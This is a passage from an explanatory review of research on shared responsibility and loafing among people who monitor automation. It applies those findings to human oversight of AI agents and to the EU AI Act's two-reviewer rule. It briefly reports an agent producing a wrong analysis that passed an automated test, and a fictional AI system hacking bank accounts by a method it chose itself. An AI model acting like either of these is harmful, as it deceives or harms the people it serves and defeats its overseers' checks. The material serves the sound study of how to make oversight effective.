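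Binding and responsibility ratings both usually fall under orders, but this doesn't show that one tracks the other, because an order changes many things at once and each measure could fall for a different reason. In the 2021 scanner results, only the ratings fell, which suggests that reported responsibility can drop without a drop in binding.

### Binding and refusal

To connect the timing measure with harmful obedience, researchers would have to show that people with weaker binding refuse fewer orders. Caspar and colleagues predicted this in their study of Rwandan students but did not find it. They had calculated that 134 people would give them a 95% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. After they discarded unreliable estimates, they had usable timing data from only 66, which lowers the chance to about 70%, so they could easily have missed a modest relationship.

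Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024), in *When the brain says "No!"*, made the same prediction before scanning 57 young adults, all of whom could do the timing task. They emphasise their results on brain activity rather than time estimates. Participants refused more orders if certain areas, including the temporoparietal junction at the side of the brain, were more active before they obeyed an order to give a shock. The researchers suggest that this activity may have strengthened the sense of agency. But they also describe the temporoparietal junction as an area that helps people understand other minds, so the activity could also mean that participants were thinking about the victim.

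The best evidence for a link comes from the 2025 study of officer cadets by Tricoche and colleagues. As predicted, cadets who refused more orders tended to show stronger binding, but refusing may have changed their estimates, rather than stronger binding leading them to refuse. In *Rejecting unfairness enhances the implicit sense of agency in the human brain*, people could accept or reject a division of money in a bargaining game, and rejecting unfair offers strengthened binding. The cadets also had weaker binding than civilians when they disobeyed. The researchers suggest that cadets do not take full authorship of a refusal, although every cadet in the study was able to refuse.

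Binding can also vary without a matching change in obedience, as it seemed to when Le and Caspar compared people who identified more or less strongly with the experimenter. Caspar and colleagues mention another study in which people with weaker binding and lower felt responsibility gave more shocks. That is again a correlation, and it concerns how many shocks people gave rather than whether they would refuse an order.

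According to Tricoche and colleagues' 2024 article, researchers in one experiment used a weak electric current to reduce activity in the right temporoparietal junction during a virtual version of Milgram's procedure. Participants then obeyed orders to harm an avatar more quickly. But obeying faster is not the same as refusing less often, and the current may have affected their concern for the avatar rather than their sense of agency. A better test would measure binding in a neutral task, before anyone has received an order, and then check whether it predicts who refuses.

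Ratings of responsibility have tracked disobedience better than the timing measure has. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, as in the study of Rwandan students, people who felt more responsible refused more orders. People who felt worse about giving shocks also refused more, so guilt or concern for the victim may explain part of the link between responsibility and refusal.

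## Experiments with people who supervise automated systems

People who oversee an automated system mostly watch it get things right. Ruth and Tom may approve hundreds of harmless deletions before a dangerous one comes up, which is very different from hearing a stranger have a seizure or obeying an order to give a shock. Several research groups have designed laboratory tasks that more closely resemble supervising an automated system.

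### Two people watching one system

Engineers often make a machine more reliable by adding a spare part. If a component fails one time in ten, two that fail independently will both fail one time in a hundred. Organisations that run power plants and aircraft apply the same reasoning to people, and researchers call this human redundancy. But unlike a machine part, a person may check less carefully when she knows that somebody else is checking too.

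*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each extra person makes everybody about 15% less reliable. Groups of two or three do better than one person, but larger groups eventually do worse. For example, if one person catches 90% of faults and each added colleague lowers everybody's rate by 15 percentage points, two people together would catch 94%, four would catch 91% and five would catch 83%.

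The psychologist Linda Skitka tested whether a second person helps in supervising an automated system. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka explains that students flew a simulated aircraft and had to press a button whenever it passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always correct.

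Her first study showed why people need to monitor an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, compared with 0.2 for students who worked without one. Missing an event because the automation missed it is called an omission error. The aid also gave six false instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average. Following a false instruction is called a commission error. Still, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84.

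Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the task made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These correlations may not reflect reduced felt responsibility, because the students may only have meant that they relied on the aid, and anybody who relied on it would have made more errors.

In the second study, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped to monitor it and did multiplication problems. Across all crews, the average was 1.85 omission errors (31%) and 3.25 commission errors out of six, and having a second person made no significant difference to either. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so the second person seems to have added much less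 than the engineering argument implies.

The study doesn't show whether the partners made less effort, because Skitka counted each crew's errors, not how often each member looked at the gauges. The co-pilots may just have been busy with their arithmetic. A companion study with pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center had no pilots working alone, so it could not measure what a second pilot added.

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin recorded each person's checks separately. In their simulated chemical plant, participants had three jobs at once: ordering chemicals, which required mental arithmetic; exchanging coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order; and monitoring an automated system that diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings. If they did nothing for five seconds, the next chamber appeared.

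Cymek and colleagues gave this task to 36 people, almost all of them students. Some worked alone. The others met a partner, who then sat behind a partition at the next workstation and shared only the monitoring. The experimenter told these pairs that only their joint result would count, and that both would get credit if either caught an error. The system made 144 diagnoses in 48 minutes, all of them correct.

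| Who was monitoring | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 112 | 78% |
| Each member of a pair | 85 | 59% |
| Either member of a pair | 125 | 87% |

People with a partner checked about a quarter less than people working alone, which is clear evidence of social loafing. The experiment had too few pairs to support Cymek and colleagues' further conclusion that loafing had cancelled out the benefit of the second person. They based it on the finding that the pairs' 125 checks were not significantly more than the 112 made by people alone (*p* = 0.18). But the number of unchecked diagnoses fell from 32 to 19, and the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of that size. If both partners had checked as often as people did alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137 diagnoses, so loafing seems to have removed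 about half of the expected gain.

More worryingly, people working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people with partners checked slightly less. The pairs were clearly ahead for the first eight minutes, but their advantage then nearly disappeared. An overseer's shift lasts much longer than 48 minutes, and nobody knows whether the decline would continue.

Participants with a partner mostly disagreed that they were solely responsible for the monitoring, so they had understood the instructions. But they did not differ significantly from people working alone in how motivated or liable they said they felt. The groups were small and the scale had only four points, so the questionnaire could have missed a modest difference. Still, checking fell by a quarter without a detectable fall in the feeling that is supposed to explain it. The partners also had a good reason to check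 less, since they were solely responsible for the other two jobs and could use the time for those. Cymek and colleagues recorded performance on those jobs but did not report it, so we can't tell whether the partners were slacking or working harder on the other jobs.

That experiment had no faults to catch, but others in the series did. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, tested 46 people and found that those with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. Domeinski and colleagues had found the same in 2007. According to Cymek and colleagues, neither study compared a pair's combined performance with one person's. People working alone had checked almost everything, so a pair had little room to do better.

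The best evidence that a second person can add nothing comes from two later experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018). Partners who expected only their joint performance to be evaluated each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and together they did no better than one person. But a 25% drop would not normally erase a pair's advantage. Suppose partners miss failures independently. If a person alone caught 80% of failures, each partner would catch 60%, and the pair would catch 84%. The pair would lose its advantage only if a person alone caught more than about 89%. Either people working alone were already catching nearly everything, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the pairs had a small advantage that the experiments could not detect.

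None of these studies compared two people with three or more, so they do not test Sagan's warning about larger groups. They also did not use an AI agent like the one Ruth and Tom oversee. The simulated automation made simple announcements, which participants could check in seconds against readings they knew to be correct. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work may have no such readings, and may need an hour to tell whether one proposal is sound.

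### When somebody will look at each person's checks

Manzey and Cymek both tried to reduce the slackening by telling some pairs that each member would receive feedback on his or her own monitoring after the session. In the study by Manzey and colleagues, partners slackened less. In Cymek's experiments, partners performed about as well as people working alone, so pairs did better than individuals. Expecting feedback was enough to produce these effects, since the feedback was to come only after the task. The results match the shouting experiments, in which measuring individuals also stopped the loafing.

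The promised feedback covered the behaviour that mattered, because the software recorded whether a participant had opened both readings, which were all she needed to verify a diagnosis. Feedback on how many diagnoses each partner had approved might have had a very different effect.

Accountability has not always helped. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, had professional pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect on how well they did. Perhaps professional pilots in a simulator already assume that somebody is judging their flying, so the instruction changed little. In an analysis after the fact, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

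Skitka's experiment with crews also tested simpler remedies. Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen significantly reduced commission errors. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand did reduce commission errors. Students who received this explanation followed an average of 2.6 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid had failed to announce.

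### Checking after somebody else

Reviewers often work one after the other, so the second can see what the first has done. In a 2022 study, Cymek and Manzey had people double-check the quality of chemical products this way. Those in the second position found that the first checker made almost no errors. Over time they checked less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. Their behaviour is understandable, because a second check is worth less when the first checker has almost always been right, but it means that a good first reviewer can make the second less useful.

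For a doctoral project reported in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) studied how inspectors look for hidden flaws in safety-critical parts, such as those in nuclear plants, without damaging them. People who believed that someone else would repeat their inspection worked as hard as people who believed they were alone. Bertović expected second checkers to make less effort when told that their predecessor was more experienced, but those who were told this performed better.

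Bertović suggests that social compensation may partly explain the result, along with limitations of the method. That would be odd, since people usually compensate for partners they believe to be weak. How people learned about the first checker may matter more. In the 2022 study, they saw for themselves, over many products, that he was nearly always right. Bertović's checkers were only given a description, which they may not have believed or thought about much.

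Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first checker with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and bad soldering. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record which parts each participant had looked at. A participant working after the robot would have seen it mark every defect correctly for half an hour or more. In the last quarter of the pictures, the robot missed five defects.

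People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups looked at about 90% of each picture and took equally long. They also rated their effort and how responsible they felt for the task similarly. The researchers suggest that people working after the robot kept moving the square over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. If so, a log of where a reviewer looked would not have shown the problem.

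The evidence for this difference is weaker than it first appears. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. Students were not randomly assigned to work with the robot, but had signed up for either a "human–robot collaboration" study or a "visual inspection" study. The difference may also have little to do with teamwork. People working alone came across a new defect every few boards, whereas people working after the robot had gone through 240 boards without finding one it had missed. The second group may have stopped expecting to find any. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving people working alone equally rare defects.

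Working after the robot made people worse at finding its mistakes, but together they still caught more defects than people working alone. In the last quarter of the session, the robot marked 19 of the 24 defects. If participants left those marks alone, they and the robot together found about 22, or 93%. People working without the robot found about 80% of the defects over the whole session. Whether loafing makes a second check pointless therefore depends on how good the first check is. Loafing matters most when the few errors the machine misses are the serious ones.

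In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), people's performance showed no loafing with a robot partner. Participants filled gift bags with coloured cotton balls and worked about as fast and as accurately alone as with a human or a robot. They reported making the least effort with the robot, but this was only a trend.

### An artificial partner who might act first

In other situations, a machine can step in at the same moment as a person. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, ran an online version of the balloon task that Ciardo and colleagues had used with a robot. Participants pressed the space bar to stop a growing circle, as late as they dared before it turned red. In some blocks, a smiling avatar called Bobby appeared, and participants believed that it could also stop the circle.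 Bobby was a program that acted on 30% of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size.

Each key press produced a tone, and the circle changed colour up to about a second later. Participants held down the space bar for as long as they thought this gap had lasted and then rated their control over the outcome. The second experiment added blocks in which Bobby watched but could not act. In the table, a smaller judged gap means stronger temporal binding.

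| Experiment | Condition | Rated control out of 100 | Judged gap as a share of the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 people) | Alone | 69 | 98% |
| First | Bobby could act | 63 | 91% |
| Second (102 people) | Alone | 72 | 89% |
| Second | Bobby watched | 70 | 87% |
| Second | Bobby could act | 62 | 84% |

When Bobby could act, participants said they had less control, but their binding was stronger. All of these results come from trials in which participants stopped the circle themselves.

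The drop in rated control is much better established than the change in binding. Across the two experiments, the data were more than 1,000 times as likely if Bobby affected the ratings as if he did not. For binding, they were only three times as likely, the lowest value that Le and colleagues count as evidence. The ratings fell when Bobby could act but not when he merely watched. Le and colleagues argue that the same is true of binding, but in the second experiment binding did not differ significantly between blocks when he could act and blocks when he watched.

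They suggest that the two measures changed for different reasons. A participant working alone had to press the key to avoid the worst result, but with Bobby there she could also leave it to him. Pressing the key was then more of a choice, which tends to strengthen binding. Her rating changed because she knew that somebody else could have decided the outcome. This explanation fits the coercion experiments, where losing a choice weakened binding. If it is right, stronger binding in someone who shares a stop button with a machine would not mean that she feels more responsible for pressing it.

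Participants stopped the circle on 82% of trials when alone and on 68% when Bobby could also stop it, and the second experiment produced a similar gap. This looks like a bystander effect, but some of the gap was unavoidable because Bobby sometimes stopped the circle first, and those trials counted as failures to act by the participant.

Le and colleagues also note that people in Ciardo's research with robots reported less control when their partner was a robot, but not when it was a mechanical pump. A machine may therefore reduce people's felt control only if they see it as acting on its own intentions. But in Le and colleagues' first experiment, people who readily attributed human qualities to machines gave about the same control ratings as people who did not.

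### Fewer options

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, the system shared the decision by removing some of the overseer's options. Only the participants left with a single action felt less responsible, and they were also the only group to choose significantly better than the others. Participants with two options did no better than those with six.

The design almost guaranteed that the one-option group would do well. The simulated AI never removed the correct action, so in the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy, participants with one option just had to click it. A real system would sometimes leave only a wrong action, and participants would probably have clicked that too. Reducing six options to two may have made no difference because the AI removed the least suitable actions first, and most people would have avoided those anyway.

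Participants could also reject every action. They did so 50 times according to the paper's results section and 44 times according to its discussion, out of about 2,800 decisions. Of the 50 rejections, 22 came from people with a single option. Rejecting everything, which Faas and colleagues call a "pseudo-choice", could not save the drone, so these low figures do not show that overseers are reluctant to use a veto. By contrast, if Ruth rejects a deletion, the records stay where they are.

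People with one option also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had known less about the situation. It is unclear whether they thought somebody else was more responsible. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. The paper's abstract reports no change for the AI system either, but its results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

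The crashes were simulated, the participants were online volunteers who presumably had little experience with drones, and they had seven seconds to choose. Professionals who expect to work with the same system for years might react differently to losing their options and to a real crash.

### Advice on whether to attack

An AI system can influence an overseer without restricting the overseer's options. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators on a battlefield. The cadets decided whether to attack, considering whether enemies were present and whether an attack might cause collateral damage. They completed one block without AI support, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI.

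The AI's input influenced what cadets decided in the morally difficult cases. They also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI, although nobody had ordered them to follow it and the decision remained theirs. The published summary reports this decrease with both the aggressive and the conservative AI, which suggests that the cadets were not only looking for an excuse for killing people. If they had been, the aggressive AI should have lowered their responsibility ratings more than the conservative one.

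An indirect measure of the cadets' sense of agency was higher in the morally difficult cases than in the others. The AI lowered their ratings, so different factors changed the two measures. Le and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single change moved the two measures in opposite directions.

Advice from an AI lowered the cadets' felt responsibility, but removing two or even four of the drone overseers' six options did not lower theirs. Differences between the experiments may explain this. Each cadet worked both with and without an AI and could compare the two, while each drone overseer saw only one version of the system. The kind of help also differed, since an AI that recommends an attack suggests an answer to the question the cadet has to decide, whereas one that rules out a few bad manoeuvres still leaves the overseer to choose among the rest.

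## What the findings predict for people who oversee AI

The experiments gave each participant one narrow job, such as reading two gauges or choosing a drone's next move. People who oversee AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, do more varied work. Passi and Singh (2026) describe three practices in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July report for the research institute Data & Society. An overseer can audit an agent's work afterward, monitor the agent while it runs, or steer it by setting limits beforehand. Ruth and Tom's approvals are part of monitoring, because the agent pauses until they answer. Whoever required two approvals for deletions was steering the agent.

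Researchers and companies discuss auditing more than any other practice, and it can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a team of five AI agents, on a trivia question that asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take an auditor half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. By contrast, people in the Berlin chemical-plant experiments could check a diagnosis in a few seconds.

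An auditor who checks only an AI agent's answer, and not the record of its work, can miss serious faults. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the results for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly's results for the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The scientists found the error only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

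### The argument against adding overseers

Research on groups seems to support a simple argument against adding overseers:

1. Several people share the oversight of an AI system.
2. Sharing a duty makes each of them feel less responsible.
3. People who feel less responsible check less and intervene less often.
4. Therefore, adding overseers adds little safety, or even reduces it.

Often, one person oversees an AI agent alone. According to Passi and Singh, companies and policymakers tend to treat the individual user as the safety mechanism, and give her pause buttons and approval prompts. She is likely to have more trouble with the amount of work than with shared responsibility. But even then, different people may set the agent's permissions, approve its actions and audit the results. Someone who knows that an audit will follow has a reason to approve requests less carefully, although an audit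 can't restore a deleted record that had no copy.

The evidence that sharing lowers felt responsibility comes mainly from experiments in which sharing also lowered each person's influence. In El Zein and colleagues' gambling experiment, participants' ratings of responsibility closely followed the chance that their choice would decide the outcome. Ruth can still stop any deletion after Tom joins her, so that result may not apply to her. Cymek and colleagues tested people monitoring automation and detected no fall in felt liability among those with a partner, but their study was small.

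It is also doubtful that overseers check less because they feel less responsible. The participants with partners checked less anyway, and the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them seemed to miss more defects without feeling less responsible. Some studies of obedience linked felt responsibility to refusing orders, but they measured the feeling after the refusals.

People who share the job of overseeing an AI might check less even if they feel no less responsible, because each may wait for someone else to do it. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) uses an economic model to show that this kind of free riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable. The volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone benefits if at least one person acts but only those who act bear the cost, leads to a similar prediction. If acting costs a fifth of the benefit it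 brings each player, the equilibrium chance that nobody acts is zero for one person, 4% for two and about 14% for six. But when Goeree and colleagues had people play the game for money, larger groups were less likely to have nobody act.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if each overseer's checking also fell far enough to cancel the extra person's contribution. Dangerous industries rely heavily on double-checking, but there is little evidence that two people catch more errors than one. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, pairs outperformed individuals only when each partner expected individual feedback. None of the experiments with overseers found that a pair did reliably worse than one person. It is therefore plausible that a second overseer adds little when neither overseer expects individual evaluation, but the claim that she makes oversight worse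 has only theoretical support.

### How far two reviewers can slacken

Suppose that a lone reviewer catches 80% of an AI system's faults. Two reviewers now share the job, and either can stop a faulty action. If each catches a proportion *p* of the faults, and they miss faults independently, the chance that both miss one is (1 − *p*)². The pair does better than the lone reviewer when

(1 − *p*)² < 0.2

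which means that *p* must be greater than 1 − √0.2, or about 55%. Each reviewer could therefore become almost a third less effective before the pair lost its advantage. But if the two always miss the same faults, the pair catches only what each catches alone, so each must stay above 80%.

Most pairs will fall between these extremes. If *r* is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses (0 when they are independent and 1 when they are identical), the chance that both miss a fault is (1 − *p*)² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

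| Correlation between misses | Each must catch more than | Pair catches if each still catches 80% | Pair catches if each slackens to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 96% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 92% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 88% | 72% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 60% |

The last column assumes that each reviewer catches a quarter fewer faults than she would alone, which is the drop *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports for partners who expected no individual feedback. With a drop that large, a correlation of only about 0.17 is enough to remove the pair's advantage.

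Reviewers can miss the same faults even when none of them slackens. Two conscientious scientists who checked only the final figures in the fruit-fly task would both have passed the faulty analysis. If the 20% of faults that a lone reviewer misses are all impossible to see in the final figures, a second person who looks at the same figures will catch none of them. Having one person check the result and the other check the agent's steps may be more useful than urging both to try harder.

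A second veto also holds up more sound requests. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of sound requests, and they make these mistakes independently, the pair will hold up nearly 10%.

### Where the job differs from the laboratory

An overseer knows that checking is her job, so she should be more likely to act than a bystander. In Moriarty's beach study, people were more likely to act if they had been asked to watch a stranger's belongings. But participants in the Berlin experiments also had an assigned duty, and they still checked less when they had a partner.

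Training should make people better at recognising faults, but may not stop them from relying on others. In Skitka's experiment, explaining the typical errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Colleagues who take the same course may also learn to overlook the same things, which would make their misses more correlated.

Repetition probably reduces checking. The Berlin pairs soon lost most of their advantage. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the circuit-board researchers say motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback, and that laboratory participants know somebody is watching them. Both points suggest the experiments underestimate how much people reduce their effort at work.

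Faults are often rarer at work than in experiments, which makes each check seem less worthwhile. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a proper check takes half an hour, a reviewer will spend about 500 hours on checks for every harmful request. That also makes it more tempting to leave the work to a colleague. Passi and Singh warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent.

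Faults in an agent's work can be ambiguous as well as rare. The biologists worried about an agent moving data between two programming languages, one that counts from zero and one that counts from one. The agent could attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the code would still run without errors and produce a plausible graph. A reviewer who is unsure whether something is wrong may be reassured by a colleague's calm. The Berlin participants sat behind partitions and checked readings they knew to be correct, so pluralistic ignorance had little chance to affect them. Ambiguity should therefore make real overseers intervene less than those experiments suggest, at least where they can see one another's reactions.

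Most workplaces log decisions, and the effect on loafing depends on what the log contains. A record of the evidence each reviewer opened would resemble the individual feedback that reduced loafing in Berlin, but a list of approvals would not.

The people an overseer could harm are usually far away. Participants in the shock experiments watched a victim's hand twitch, but Ruth will probably never meet a customer whose records she deletes. If Bandura was right that a sense of responsibility does little to protect victims whose suffering people cannot see, this distance should weaken her restraint. On the other hand, a fault in the simulated chemical plant would have hurt nobody, and real consequences could make professionals more careful than the students in Berlin were.

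### The EU rule on two separate checks

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires two people to check certain decisions involving remote biometric identification. In this kind of identification, an AI system recognises people from their faces or other bodily features without their active involvement. The European Commission gives the example of a system that compares a picture from a security camera with a database of pictures from the internet. A system that looks for banned visitors at a stadium entrance is not covered if visitors have to take an active part in being identified.

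The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* forbids an organisation to act on an identification unless two or more people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Each of them must be competent, trained and authorised to do so. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most obvious users of identification systems, so these exceptions could cover many of the most serious cases.

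The rule will not apply to this category until 2 December 2027, the date set by an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Systems already in use by then will generally come under the rule only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

"Separately" could mean that each person makes her own check, or that each checks without knowing the other's verdict. Under *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. It may be enough for the system to record their separate verifications automatically. This seems to allow an operator to confirm a match and a colleague who can see her verdict to then confirm it too.

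Experiments give reasons to prefer the stricter meaning. People in Cymek and Manzey's 2022 study could see that a first checker made almost no errors, and they checked less over time. In another experiment, most students did not report smoke because two confederates stayed calm. Bertović's second inspectors had only heard that the first inspector was experienced, and they did not slacken, so the effect may depend on seeing someone's actual results.

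Hiding the verdict would not be enough to stop people from relying on each other. Cymek and colleagues' participants were not told when their partners had found an error, and they still checked less than people working alone. None of these studies involved matching faces, but two people reviewing face matches may also tend to miss the same errors. A system that searches for the most similar face will tend to make mistakes with lookalikes, which are likely to fool both reviewers. If a lone reviewer would catch 80% of false matches, but each member of a pair caught 60% and their misses had a correlation of 0.5, the pair would catch only 72%.

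The Act does require some individual accountability. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists the minimum contents of the logs for these systems, which include the identity of the people who verified each result but not what each person compared or how long they spent. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers ways regulators might test compliance with such rules, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. For Article 14(5), a checklist could confirm that two names appear in the log. An experiment could add known false matches to the queue and count how many the pair let through, which would detect both slackening and correlated misses.

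### What four design changes would do

The explanations for inaction imply different remedies. Diffusion of responsibility, pluralistic ignorance and strategic waiting all involve other people. With restricted choice, however, a reviewer feels less responsible for approving because there is no real alternative.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if an organisation makes only one change. "Untested" means only that none of the experiments described so far tested the prediction.

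| Change | Diffusion of responsibility | Pluralistic ignorance | Strategic waiting | Restricted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name one owner for each decision | Owner checks more, colleague less (tested elsewhere) | No change if the owner can still see a calm colleague (untested) | Owner checks more, colleague less (tested elsewhere) | No change unless the owner gains options (untested) |
| Hide the other reviewer's verdict | No change (tested on overseers) | More interventions (tested elsewhere) | Little change (tested on overseers) | No change (untested) |
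| Log each person's checks | Little change (tested on overseers) | No change (untested) | More checking (tested on overseers) | No change (untested) |
| Give a real option to refuse | No change (untested) | No change (untested) | More refusals if refusing costs less (tested elsewhere) | More felt responsibility and more refusals (tested elsewhere) |

A "tested" prediction has not necessarily been confirmed, and several of the tests are indirect. The evidence for naming an owner comes from Moriarty's beach study, which did not include a second person with a lesser duty. Diffusion of responsibility and strategic waiting both predict that such a person would do less, so naming an owner would not show which explanation is right.

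Naming one reviewer as the owner might not improve safety much. Suppose two reviewers who share a duty each catch 60% of faults independently, so together they catch 84%. If the named owner's rate goes back up to 80% but her colleague stops checking, the pair catches only 80%. The change helps only if the colleague still catches more than 20% of faults.

Hiding overseers' verdicts from each other should help most if pluralistic ignorance is the main problem. The evidence for this is Stalder's comparison of bystanders who could see or talk to one another with bystanders who could not, which is only suggestive because the emergencies differed. The evidence on diffusion and strategic waiting among overseers comes from the Berlin study, where partners slackened even though they did not learn each other's results. A better test would randomly assign pairs to see or not see each other's verdicts.

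Logging individual checks has the most direct support, because the promise of individual feedback reduced slackening in both the study by Manzey and colleagues and *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. These results fit strategic waiting better than diffusion of responsibility, because the duty was still shared. But expecting feedback might also make people feel more responsible, so the results don't rule out diffusion.

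A person has a real option to refuse if refusing would prevent the harm and would not be punished. The drone overseers in Faas and colleagues' experiment had no such option, so the results show that people feel less responsible when only one option remains, but do not show what they would do with an effective veto. In Caspar and colleagues' second 2018 experiment, agents who were free to ignore a commander's instructions did so about a third of the time. Strategic waiting also predicts more refusals if an organisation makes refusing less burdensome, for example by not penalising reviewers for delays. Kopányi-Peuker's experiment supports this for groups of three, but not for larger ones.

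### Blaming a person who had little control

Naming an owner and recording her checks can also make her a scapegoat. Passi and Singh use the terms "liability sponge" and "moral crumple zone" for a user who absorbs the blame for a failure that other people's decisions made likely. A user who can pause an AI agent but can't tell what it has done doesn't have much control, even though OpenAI, as Passi and Singh quote, assures users of ChatGPT's agent mode that "you're always in control".

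Chockler and Halpern's definitions help explain why this is unfair. If Ruth has a working veto, the loss of the records depends on her approval, and her degree of responsibility is 1. But if the request gave no sign of danger, and she reasonably believed that only one such request in 1,000 was harmful, her degree of blame for approving it is 1/1,000. An organisation that punishes her simply because her name is in the log is treating her degree of responsibility as if it were her degree of blame.

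Some people blame a user who had little control. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States to judge a fictional case in which an AI system made money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had told the system to hack the accounts, they gave her an average blame rating of 87 on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50 when she had asked only for money and the system chose the method, and 49 when the system chose both the goal and the method.

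The participants blamed the AI system more than the user in the last two cases, at 74 and 73. In another version of the story, which included the system's developer, they judged that the user had contributed less to the harm. An inquiry that considers only the reviewer and the AI system may therefore assign the reviewer more responsibility than one that also examines the developer. But the participants were judging a user who had given the system a task or talked to it. A reviewer who had signed off on its work might be blamed more.

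Concentrating blame could also make oversight worse. A reviewer who expects punishment for every failure may refuse sound requests, or spend her time documenting her decisions instead of checking. Her managers and the system's developers may feel less pressure to fix faults if someone else will take the blame. The Halloween experiment only partly supports this last worry, since having another child to blame encouraged theft only when that child was also anonymous.

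Passi and Singh therefore recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to carry it out. They also want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access, inspect its records or make it repeat a task. Ruth could reasonably be held responsible for the decision to delete records if she had those powers and could spend half an hour on a doubtful request. If her manager expects her to clear hundreds of requests a day, making her responsible will make her easier to blame without making her more likely to catch a dangerous one.
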